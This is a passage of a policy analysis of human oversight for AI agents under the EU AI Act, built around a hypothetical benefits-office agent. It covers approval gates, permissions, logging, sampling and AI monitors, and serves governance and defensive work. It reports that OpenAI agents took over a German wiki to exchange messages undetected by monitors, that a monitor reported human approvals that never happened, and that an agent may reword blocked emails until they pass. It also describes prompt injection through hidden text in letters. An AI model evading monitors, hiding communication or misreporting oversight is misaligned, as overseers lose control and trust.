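Some public authorities may have longer to comply with the EU AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems do not apply to those on the market before a cut-off date unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Commission, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that adopted an agent before the cut-off and did not change its design significantly could therefore run it for years without the oversight and assessment that the Act requires for newer systems. In practice,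 developers update agents so often that few may remain exempt.

The rules that already apply do little for a claimant whose benefit was wrongly suspended, because they require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious large-scale risks. The voluntary code of practice for these providers names four risks that they must always examine, which Gardhouse and colleagues list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also expects providers to test their models as agents with tools.

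The transparency duties relate more directly to everyday harms. Nannini and colleagues argue that these duties protect everyone an agent contacts, so the recipient of an email should be told that software wrote it. On this reading, the email to Rob Pike would have needed a disclosure if the Act had applied to it, but the disclosure would not have stopped the email. Until December 2027, benefit claimants in the EU will still get most of their protection from the GDPR and national administrative law.

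### Whether the Act demands live supervision

The wording of Article 14 partly supports a duty to supervise agents live. It requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, and a stop button has little value if nobody is there to press it. An agent that runs overnight while its overseers sleep would seem to fail this requirement.

There are two good arguments against reading Article 14 so strictly. First, the period of use can mean the months or years in which an organisation uses a system, rather than every second of every run. Second, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the Act generally forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two qualified people have confirmed it. This rule would be largely unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to check every action of every high-risk system.

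Nannini and colleagues take a middle position. They emphasise that the overseer's abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", so the kind of oversight needed depends on the risk that remains after other precautions. For some of an agent's actions, reviewing them afterwards can be enough. But if an action is irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider needs a way for people to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation before the action or limits that the deployer can adjust.

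This is the most convincing reading, and under it the timing of human review can differ within a single run. The benefits agent could search payroll records at night and have a person review the searches later, provided the office could justify them at all. It could not suspend payments immediately and leave the review for later, because a family may miss its rent before anyone reads the log. If suspensions took effect after three weeks, a review the next morning might be enough, since the caseworker could still cancel them. But a person would need to check a letter that reveals a claimant's address before the agent sent it.

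The weakness of this position is that the Act leaves it mainly to the provider to decide which risks are acceptable, and the provider wants to sell an agent that needs few staff. An authority can disagree, but it might not examine the system until people have complained. Technical standards will give providers detailed instructions, which could reduce this freedom. Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote in May 2026 that the standards were still unfinished, and they want them to explain how human oversight should work for agents. An international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, is of limited help because, according to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes that a system presents separate results to a human reviewer.

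Live supervision can also delay work, since an agent that stops for every approval may wait all night. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the work that depends on the pending action. The benefits agent could hold one benefit suspension for a caseworker to review and continue with the other 1,999 claims. This would remove a common reason for switching approvals off, but it would not make the caseworker more attentive. They also cite a warning from a legal analysis of Article 14 that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures she could not have prevented. An office could comply with a strict duty of live supervision by hiring such a person without making its claimants any safer.

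### Whether the existing rules are enough for agents

The European Commission's preliminary view is that AI agents don't need a separate category, though it says the AI Office will consider new strategies if necessary. The office has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act should regulate AI systems by what they do, since a law written around today's agents would soon be out of date. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways that nobody can trace.

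Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents but argue that it falls short in practice. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but an agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no correct answer to measure it against. This is a real problem for housing but a smaller one for the benefits agent, because there is usually a correct answer about what a claimant is entitled to. They also point out that the Act's rules on data are written for a fixed set of training data, whereas an agent keeps collecting personal information as it works.

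Their criticism of the security rules is less persuasive. They note that the Act lists familiar attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data, but does not mention prompt injection. However, as Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by malicious outsiders to alter their use or performance. A letter with hidden instructions to the benefits agent is such an attempt. The difficulty is in meeting this duty, because no developer can yet guarantee that its agent will resist every such letter.

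Much of the disagreement is about whether detailed guidance can fix the Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for technical standards and guidance from the AI Office before they ask for new legislation. Guidance could specify what a stop button must do, but extending Article 27 to private employers or adding tenant screening to the high-risk list would require a change to the law.

The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The Commission called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit institute. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* sets out the shared position of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The two bodies argue that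 traditional safeguards are no longer enough, but they also want the EU to enforce the AI Act and not weaken existing law. Low-risk uses could advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.

The advisers' statement usefully refers to reversibility, because the AI Act's high-risk list classifies systems by purpose rather than by whether their actions can be undone. An agent that books travel is not high-risk under the Act, but it may still send someone else's passport details to the wrong hotel. The statement has no legal force.

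### The Council of Europe and Singapore

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and signing alone does not oblige a country to apply it. It covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each country may apply the treaty's rules or address the risks another way.

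The convention requires oversight suited to the context and risks, but does not specify whether anyone must watch a system live. It also requires countries to have AI's risks to human rights assessed repeatedly. The Council of Europe adopted a method for this, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. An organisation first examines the context, then consults the people who may be affected, assesses the harms and plans how to reduce them. It assesses harms by their scale, scope and reversibility, as in the UN test for severity, and also by their probability. The method is voluntary, but it includes consultation, which neither Article 27 nor the rest of the AI Act requires of deployers. A benefits office that spoke to claimants might learn that many have moved recently, which its own files would not show.

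Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. To judge the risk, an organisation considers what the agent can do, including whether it can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should check regularly that this approval still works, because reviewers may come to trust the agent too much.

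This approach would treat an agent that can publish under its own name as risky even if its official task was to improve a chart library. On the dispute over Article 14, it would take much the same position as Nannini and colleagues, with live approval for some actions and later review for others. But the framework is voluntary and creates no rights for affected people. A claimant whose payment stopped could not rely on it in court, whereas an EU authority will be able to fine a deployer that breaches Article 26.

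## Limits set before the agent acts

Anticipatory oversight means deciding, before an agent starts, which of its actions will need a person's approval. Someone has to make that decision whether the law demands live supervision or accepts a later review. Developers have built many tools to enforce limits set in advance, and some have done well in tests. But the tests mostly measure protection against attackers and unsafe commands, and a claimant is at least as likely to be harmed by an ordinary mix-up between two people with the same name.

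### The case for deciding in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that live supervision and later review both have limits that better staff could not remove. In their example, a research leader uses an AI agent as a secretary. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of delegating, but if she looks only at overall patterns, harm can build up before she notices.

Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined requests are theirs. The leader considers supervising students central to her job and would never have agreed to this, but she could not have noticed the pattern from any single refusal. A weekly review might reveal it if she thought to compare students with other people, but by then the students would have gone a week without help.

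Managers who delegate to people usually set goals beforehand and assess the results later. This works partly because employees learn an organisation's expectations through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues think there is no reliable equivalent for an AI agent, so the person delegating the work, whom they call the principal, has to state her expectations explicitly. They call the result a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content.

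| Part of the agenda | What it settles | Example for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first in a conflict | Correct payments matter more than a short queue |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and contacts it may use | It may read payroll records but not social media |
| Considerations | What to weigh when the rules give no clear answer | A family should not lose income over an unclear record |
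| Escalation triggers | When it must hand over to a person | Two people in the payroll data share the claimant's name |

The agenda will never be complete, because rules have exceptions that nobody thinks of until they occur. The research leader might let the agent decline unsolicited press requests, then find that one came from an old collaborator who was writing as a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore describe a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, the principal writes the agenda and may test a draft on simulated cases. The agent then runs within it. In the inspection phase, she reviews what the agent did, with input from the people it affected. She looks for commitments she forgot to write down, conflicts the agenda didn't resolve and objections that others could reasonably raise, then revises the agenda before the next run. A person still steps in during a run when an escalation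 trigger is met.

This account assumes that one person supervises her own agents. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it needs further work to cover an institution or several people who share oversight. In a benefits office, a policy team might write the rules, technical staff set the permissions and caseworkers read the results. A caseworker who discovered a missing rule might have no power to add it.

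### Four points of failure

In a specification failure, the agenda is wrong or leaves out something important. The benefits office made this mistake when it left "changed significantly" undefined.

In a translation failure, the agenda is sound but the technical system does not put it into a form the agent can follow. For example, the office might require a caseworker to examine every uncertain payroll match, but the payroll tool returns only a salary and has no field for uncertainty.

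A compliance failure occurs during the run, when the agent breaks a limit the system was supposed to enforce. An inspection failure occurs when nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda, through carelessness or because the records are unreadable.

Each type of failure needs a different repair. More training for caseworkers won't add the missing field to the payroll tool. Robodebt had both a specification failure, because its calculation was unlawful, and an inspection failure, because officials ignored the tribunals that rejected the calculation.

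### Permissions and lists of allowed services

A model may ignore a written instruction, so Nannini and colleagues want other software to enforce the limits. They recommend that an agent receive credentials only for the action it is about to take, and that the software authorise each tool call separately.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a related method called tool fencing, in which the tool checks each request before acting and rejects forbidden targets or values. The benefits office's payment tool could accept only the claim number of the current run. If a letter with hidden instructions misled the agent, the agent still could not change another family's payment.

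Such limits take work to set up and maintain, and if they are too narrow, the agent can't finish legitimate tasks. They also fail when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action. The agent that confused two people with the same name suspended a payment it had permission to suspend. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the same command may be safe in a disposable test environment and dangerous in a live system, so a simple list of permitted commands is not enough.

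The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends a catalogue of approved services for each use of an agent. The catalogue limits where data can go and blocks calls to nonexistent services, which language models sometimes generate. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations does not need web access if it has an up-to-date collection of the texts.

Such a list would have prevented the unwanted email to Rob Pike if it had excluded outgoing mail. It might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's agent was looking for published health statistics and a sensible list could have included the portal that publishes them. OpenAI would also have had to limit what the agent could do there, for instance by blocking it from writing files.

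### Caps, circuit breakers and stop functions

A cap on steps or spending ends a run before a mistake can grow. The AEPD also recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt an agent automatically when they detect an anomaly such as an endless loop or access to large amounts of data.

These limits have to count the actions that can cause harm. A wrong date format could make the benefits agent suspend all 2,000 payments in one night, but each claim would still take 12 steps, so the agent would never reach a cap on steps per run. A cap of 120 suspensions a night would halt it after the first 120 households. But that cap would not prevent the 29 wrongful suspensions among the 100 on an ordinary night, and it could block correct suspensions after a general pay rise.

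A stop function lets a person halt the agent when something unexpected happens. Halting it leaves work unfinished, so some households may wait longer for a payment. The function is useless if nobody knows there is a problem, as in the Medicare case. It also does not undo earlier actions. If the bank has already received the night's list of suspensions, the office must withdraw that list separately.

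### Approval gates

The AEPD advises organisations to require approval before high-impact actions and irreversible ones, such as payments, messages and permanent deletions. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task, and for anything above a limit the user has set. Where an automated process could greatly affect people's rights, organisations may have two people check it. The second check doubles the staff time and adds little if both people see the same incomplete information on screen.

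*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses a similar policy as a rule:

ask a person if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. Suppose τ is 95% and the agent is 97% sure that a suspension is correct. The first condition does not apply, but the second does if the office has classed suspensions as irreversible.

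The second condition matters most for the claimant with a namesake, because an agent that has confused two people may have high confidence in the match. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which always stop the agent at a fixed step, from escalation, which stops it only when it detects that it needs help. Escalation saves staff time but would probably not have caught the namesake error.

Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent classifies incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. Once the classifier had become accurate enough, the team left out a checkpoint before each email and sent only low-confidence items to a person. Safin and Balta treat these emails as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake. But a colleague who receives someone's medical certificate by mistake has still seen it, and they give no figures on how often documents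 went to the wrong recipient.

Approval gates take staff time and delay the work, and they fail when tired reviewers approve everything. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) also warns that people trust plausible plans too readily, so the gate should come at the irreversible step. In the public collection of agent designs it examined, 36% included human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions and for changes to live systems. That figure describes what developers build and doesn't show whether the approvers catch mistakes.

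To reduce interruptions, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a separate model to sort each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. The refuse option is valuable because a tired reviewer cannot approve an action the software has already refused.

### Holding one action while other work continues

In an ordinary design such as *SemaClaw* (2026), the software saves the pending tool call with its details and the agent's reasons, then pauses until the user answers. Nannini and colleagues propose a selective pause, which would let other work on the same claim continue.

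Suppose the benefits agent proposes a suspension and also has to record a new telephone number. The software holds the suspension and works out which planned steps depend on it. The agent can record the number at once, but the letter announcing the suspension has to wait. When a caseworker approves the suspension two days later, the software checks the waiting steps against current information before releasing them, because the claimant may have uploaded a payslip in the meantime.

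The method could fail to hold steps that contain the same mistake but do not depend on the held action. If the agent also used the namesake's salary to recalculate the claimant's housing support, the software could let that change through while the caseworker was still considering the suspension. A safer design would hold every change that relied on the doubtful record. Nannini and colleagues do not report a test of their proposal.

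### Delayed execution

Safin and Balta use the term "write staging" for a design in which the agent creates a draft and the official record changes only after a separate confirmation. If the draft is wrong, staff can discard it. Some databases support this directly, and others need an extra layer of software, which slows the process.

If the benefits office delayed each suspension by three weeks, it could first ask the claimant whether she works for the employer in the payroll record. She is the person most likely to notice a mistake, and she could respond before losing any money. But about 71 of the 100 suspensions proposed each night are correct, so the office would overpay those households for three weeks and might later ask for the money back.

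A delay achieves nothing if nobody reads the claimants' replies. The office must also decide what happens to draft suspensions that staff have no time to review. If they take effect anyway, families will miss rent in busy months. Letting them lapse would lead to overpayments instead, which most families would find easier to cope with, provided the office did not demand the whole sum back at once.

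Reversing an action is a poor substitute for delaying it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between tasks, found a way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still. *POLAR* (2026) points out that some systems reverse an agent's recorded actions only after a failure, so nobody can check the recovery method beforehand.

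### The Spanish authority's "rule of 2"

The AEPD also sets out a minimum rule that an agent without human supervision should not combine all three of these abilities: processing unchecked material, accessing sensitive information and acting automatically. The rule derives from a 2021 security rule for web browsers. Nannini and colleagues trace the version for agents to the programmer Simon Willison, who called a similar combination the "lethal trifecta", and to a security framework that Meta published in October 2025.

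The AEPD describes an agent that reads any incoming email, can search its user's sensitive files and sends replies by itself. Anyone could email it hidden instructions to disclose those files. The benefits agent has the same three abilities, because it reads uploaded documents, searches payroll records and changes payments. The office would have to remove one of these abilities.

| Abilities the agent keeps | The AEPD's condition | What this means for the benefits agent |
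|---|---|---|
| Unchecked material and sensitive data | No automatic actions without human supervision | A caseworker approves every change and letter |
| Sensitive data and automatic actions | The information must be secure and intact | It uses verified payroll data and never opens uploaded documents |
| Unchecked material and automatic actions | No access to sensitive or personal data | Hardly possible, since every claim contains personal data |

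The rule is easy to apply and addresses a serious danger, but the AEPD describes it as a minimum focused on cybersecurity. An agent that used only verified payroll data could satisfy it and still mix up two people with the same name. Robodebt could have satisfied it too, because its tax records were genuine but the government used them wrongly.

The AEPD's other safeguards cover some of these gaps. An organisation can fix the main stages of a task by hand and leave only the details to the agent. For example, the benefits office could require the agent to open the payslip before it proposes a suspension, although a fixed order would suit unusual cases less well. The organisation can also switch off an agent's long-term memory for high-risk steps, so that one wrong note doesn't influence later checks. But the agent then also loses correct information, and may ask a claimant for a document she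 has already explained.

### Sorting the benefits agent's actions

An office can do much of this sorting before the agent first runs. *Revisable by Design* explains that the tools available for a task determine what share of its actions can be reversed. Safin and Balta likewise separate changes that are easy to undo from those that are hard to undo. The table adds severity as a criterion and gives one possible result for the benefits agent.

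| Action | Can the office undo it? | Severity if wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claimant's own file | Nothing changes, though reading intrudes on privacy | Low | Act freely |
| Draft a case note that later runs cannot use as evidence | Yes | Low | Act freely |
| Ask for a missing document for the first or second time | No, but staff can correct the request | Low | Act and notify a caseworker |
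| Draft a suspension dated three weeks ahead | Yes, although the claimant may worry | Moderate | Act and notify a caseworker and the claimant |
| Put a suspension into effect | Only until the claimant misses a payment | High | Wait for approval |
| Send a letter to a recently changed address | No | High | Wait for approval |
| Ask for the same document a third time | No, since the claimant has lost weeks | High | Never; a caseworker takes over |
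| Write to anyone in a domestic violence case | No | Very high | Never |
| Record that someone committed fraud | Only partly, once other authorities have seen it | Very high | Never |

One tool can appear under several rules. The benefits agent uses the same payment tool to continue a payment and to suspend one, so the software must check both the tool's name and the requested value. Waghmare and Sufi designed their reversibility classes to work this way, with cautious defaults.

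The office would still have about 100 suspensions to approve for each night's checks, but the three-week delay would let caseworkers do this during the day, with the claimant's reply in front of them. That should help them tell wrong suspensions from right ones.

The table classifies single actions, so it would not reveal that most wrongful suspensions affected people with two jobs. The office would find this only by examining results across many claims. The limit on document requests does address a harmful sequence of actions, but only because someone had anticipated it.

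### Evidence from tests

Waghmare and Sufi tested their approval system on 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular action. The system would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have required it in 18. The system added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, or about one per 134 runs, which is probably too few to tire the people reviewing them.

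The sample of attacks is small. A system that missed one attack in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 29. The result also shows only that a person would have had the chance to refuse, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment did not refuse.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes RTBAS, a system that adjusts its approval requests to the estimated risk. RTBAS prevented every targeted attack in its tests and made the agent only 2% less useful, which the survey calls the strongest published result. *SAFETY SENTRY* reports that its model chose between execute, ask and refuse more accurately than the comparison models, and also worked on a service outside its training.

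None of these results shows how many people an agent would wrongly affect in everyday administration. To find out, a benefits office could run its agent on old claims with and without each limit, then count the wrongful suspensions, delayed payments and hours of staff time. Safin and Balta say their methods still need empirical validation, and the AEPD presents its safeguards as guidance, without test results. Baum and colleagues' account is philosophical, and it leaves open how people write agendas in practice and how many records a reviewer can inspect before losing concentration.

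### Whether advance limits give an illusion of control

One objection is that written limits create false confidence, because nobody can foresee everything an agent will encounter. Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda doesn't have to be complete. Escalation triggers can send unfamiliar cases to a person, and people can add whatever inspection shows the first version missed. They also hold that the principal must answer for harm she could not have foreseen, because she had the chance to take precautions.

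This reply is convincing when early mistakes are mild, but a better rule next month doesn't help a family that has already missed its rent. Limiting what a system can do protects people better than trying to predict what will cause its errors. If an office requires a caseworker to approve every suspension before it takes effect, it doesn't need to predict whether an error will come from two people sharing a name, a wrong date or hidden text in a letter. The protection then depends on how well the caseworker does her job.

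Baum and colleagues use "illusion of control" for a different danger, that an organisation may write an agenda and hold regular reviews without changing what the agent does. They accept that their approach cannot rule this out but argue that it makes the pretence easier to recognise. An organisation that takes the process seriously gives reasons for the rules in its agenda and inspects whole sequences of actions. But claimants and courts can recognise a pretence only if they can see the agenda and the inspection records. One useful sign would be whether inspections had ever led the office to change a limit.

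Baum and colleagues also set demanding technical conditions. The system must preserve the reasons behind the rules, keep records that people can check against the agenda, and apply revisions quickly. They doubt that current agents meet these conditions, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. The benefits office would then leave suspensions to its staff for now, even if a caseworker would have approved each one.

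## Records, monitoring and incident reports

People can improve the limits they set for an agent in advance only if someone later finds out what the agent did under them. When an agent runs unattended, the software's records are often the only evidence. They should allow an outsider, such as an auditor or a judge, to work out what happened to one claimant and whether the same thing happened to others.

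### What a stranger needs to reconstruct a run

When the benefits agent confused a claimant with someone of the same name, the supervisor's screen showed only an income above the limit. To find the mistake, an investigator would need a log, a record that software writes automatically as events occur. The log should include the arguments of each tool call, the values the agent sends with its request, such as the name it searches for.

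| What to record | In the benefits example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The nightly schedule and the claim number | Whether the run should have started |
| Instructions | The rules and the model version in use that night | Whether the rule or the agent was at fault |
| Data read | Both payroll records that the search returned | That there was a second person with the same name |
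| Tool calls and arguments | The search terms and the value "suspend" | Whether the agent searched by name alone |
| Permissions and approvals | The login used and any caseworker who agreed | Whether anyone authorised the suspension |
| Hand-overs | The salary passed to the second agent | Where a "possible match" became a certain one |
| Outcome | The payment status and the letter | Whether the payment really stopped |
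| Person affected | The claimant and her namesake | Whom the office must contact |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) points out that a log may record a database query but omit its arguments and the data it returned. Such a log could have an entry for every payroll search and still not show that a search returned the records of another person with the same name.

Records of failed attempts matter too. Nian and colleagues imagine a policy check that blocks an agent from sending an email. The agent then changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or kept trying until it got round the check.

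A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a benefits office requires a caseworker to approve every suspension, but its log has no field for approvals. Even if the log contained 24,000 entries a night, nobody could tell from them whether the office had followed its rule. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results for each check: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to tell. An office can avoid the third result by working out, before the agent starts, which entries would prove a breach of each limit.

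Most logs list events in order but don't show which steps relied on earlier ones. If the agent opened a payslip and a payroll record before suspending the payment, either could have been the reason. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing these dependencies from an ordinary log, but the work is preliminary, and there is no established test of whether the reconstructions are right.

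When one agent passes work to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording who asked, what the task was, which authorisation the agent used, the time and the result. All entries for the same job share a reference number, so an investigator can follow the job from agent to agent.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry is connected to the one before it through a hash, a short code computed from the data, so that changing one entry breaks its link to the next. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders verify the log without relying on the organisation's own system.

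Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered the stronger kinds of protection against tampering with records. In their tests, software that checked each action beforehand and wrote a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to leave this protection out. However, a signature only protects an entry from undetected changes and does not show that the entry was true when it was written.

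### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An investigator could ask the agent why it suspended the payment. It might answer that the claimant's income was above the limit, which matches her file but does not explain why the file was wrong. A language model composes such an answer afterwards from the text available to it, so the answer can sound plausible even if the reason it gives played no part in the action.

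Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations help with oversight and legal claims only if they accurately describe what the system did. The reasoning an agent writes while it works is often more useful than a later explanation, but it may also be incomplete. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

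The claimant's case should therefore rest on the payroll search, the two records it returned and the payment status in the office's database. The agent's explanation can help locate relevant evidence.

### Tracing an agent to its deployer

People outside an organisation can't open its logs, and they may not know which organisation to ask. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, could not identify the agent's operator. An agent identifier is a code that accompanies an agent's actions and can be traced to whoever runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) presents identifiers as a broader form of watermark because they also cover what an agent does through other services.

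*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim of agent identifiers as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. A website could use an identifier to check whom it is dealing with, and an investigator could use it afterwards to attribute an action. It would also help people stop an agent that is causing harm.

Ordinary logins only partly show which AI agent took an action. Programs often use OAuth tokens to access other programs on someone's behalf. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that such a token can't link an agent's activity across different services or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. If a benefits office ran ten copies at once, an investigator could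 then tell which one had changed a payment.

The identifier also has to reach the person affected. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bank, which should pass on an AI system's identifier to the other party when it handles a payment from that system. There may be several companies between the model and its user, so an identifier that names only the model's developer could send a claimant to the wrong company.

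An identifier would have helped Shambaugh only if someone had verified the operator's identity. Websites could refuse agents without a verified identifier, but a person who runs an agent at home might disguise it as a human. Identifiers can also be stolen, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. Someone who uses an agent to contact a clinic or a newspaper has good reason not to give her name to every website the agent visits. A safer design would show the website only a code and let a court or regulator obtain the operator's name.

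### Alerts, samples and outcomes

Automated alerts can flag a problem while the agent is still running. For example, an alert could halt the night's work if suspensions reached 300 instead of the usual 100. It would not catch the 29 wrongful suspensions on an ordinary night, because the usual 100 includes them. Someone also has to receive the alert and have the power to act on it, and at 3 a.m. the office may be empty.

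In a sampled review, a person reads some of the completed runs. Statistics can tell the office how many she needs to read. If a proportion p of cases contain an error and she chooses cases at random, the chance that n cases are all free of errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, she has to bring this down to 5%, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. She needs 59 cases at an error rate of 5%, 299 at 1%, and almost 3,000 at 0.1%. If she reads 299 cases and finds no errors, the rate is probably below 1%, but a rate of 0.9% would still mean 18 wrong results a night out of 2,000 claims.

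The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs 373 cases at an error rate of 1%. The formula also assumes that the sample covers the whole period. If a fault occurs on only one of 68 nights, a sample from any other night will not include it.

The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues had to read at least 40 conversations a week between them. Reading 40 different conversations chosen at random would have given them a 95% chance of seeing a fault only if it occurred in at least 7% of conversations.

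Which cases a reviewer checks can matter more than how many she checks. The benefits agent wrongly suspends about 1.5% of the claims it checks, so a reviewer would need to check about 200 random claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful suspension. If she sampled only from the 100 suspensions, 29 of which are wrongful, she would need to check nine for the same chance.

The same approach helps to find harm to small groups. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 claimants have two jobs, and the agent wrongly suspends six of them each night. A random sample of 299 checks has about a 41% chance of missing all six errors. The office would need to sample 998 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a single wrong file might still look like an accident. If it sampled only people with two jobs, nine files would give the same chance.

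To see how the agent treated other people in the same position, the office has to compare outcomes by group, for example how often the agent suspends payments to women and men, or to people born in the country and abroad. Reading individual files cannot show this. In the Dutch childcare case, an official who opened a selected file could not see similar applications from Dutch parents that the model had not selected. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the difference only by comparing whole years of applications.

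Investigators can sometimes find discrimination by examining the software, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it found a nationality indicator. An agent built on a language model has no list of indicators to examine, so comparing outcomes is often the only way to reveal unequal treatment.

A difference between groups on a single night may be due to chance. The agent suspends 5% of all payments, so it would suspend about one in a group of 20 on average, but chance alone would produce three or more on about 8% of nights. The office should therefore combine several weeks of results before drawing a conclusion. Even a lasting difference may have a lawful reason, such as more frequent changes of income in one group, so the office also has to compare people in similar circumstances and check whether the suspensions were correct.

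Some patterns are visible only across organisations. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and interviews job applicants and decides whom to hire. They suggest that the worst effects may appear only when someone examines many companies together. For example, one employer might reject three disabled applicants, which is too few to show a pattern.

The benefits office may also not know its claimants' ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Deployers may do so only in exceptional cases. This is awkward for the office, because it has the claimants' files and the provider usually doesn't.

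### Using AI to monitor AI

Another AI system could read all of a night's 2,000 checks before the bank processed the suspensions, which no single person could do. An AI monitor may be the only reviewer fast enough to prevent harm that becomes irreversible within hours.

Evaluations such as *SAFETY SENTRY* give some reason for optimism but rarely measure harm to the people affected. A monitor can also report human involvement where there was none, as Claude sometimes did when it classified tool calls for Anthropic. An office that used such a monitor to check whether caseworkers were approving suspensions, as its rule required, could conclude that they had approved suspensions they had never seen.

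Monitoring also failed in a large incident in 2026. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, made roughly 18,000 posts and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. It is unclear what part, if any, AI monitors played, so the incident is evidence against the monitoring arrangements as a whole rather than against AI monitors in particular.

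An agent and its monitor may also share errors. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the wrongful suspensions caused by the agent's own mistakes, but none of those caused by a wrong payroll record, because it uses the same record. If the agent's own mistakes cause all 29 wrongful suspensions, the monitor misses about six each night. If wrong records cause half of them, it misses about 17. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also misinterpret the same instruction, and hidden text in a claimant's letter could mislead both.

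The office can reduce this risk by giving the monitor information that the agent did not select, such as the claimant's identity number from an official register. It can also use a model from another developer, although two models may still have similar weaknesses. To find out what the monitor misses, the office can plant known errors and have people sample the cases that the monitor passed, since reviewing only its warnings would reveal just the false alarms.

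### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires records and monitoring for high-risk systems, such as the benefits agent, but most of these duties do not yet apply.

| Rule | Who must do what | When it applies to the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The provider builds the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring | December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | The provider and the deployer keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | December 2027 |
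| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system and reports risks and serious incidents | December 2027 |
| Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life | Probably December 2027 |
| Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | Probably December 2027 |
| Article 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation required by the Act | Probably December 2027 |
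| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller reports personal data breaches, within 72 hours where feasible | Already applies |

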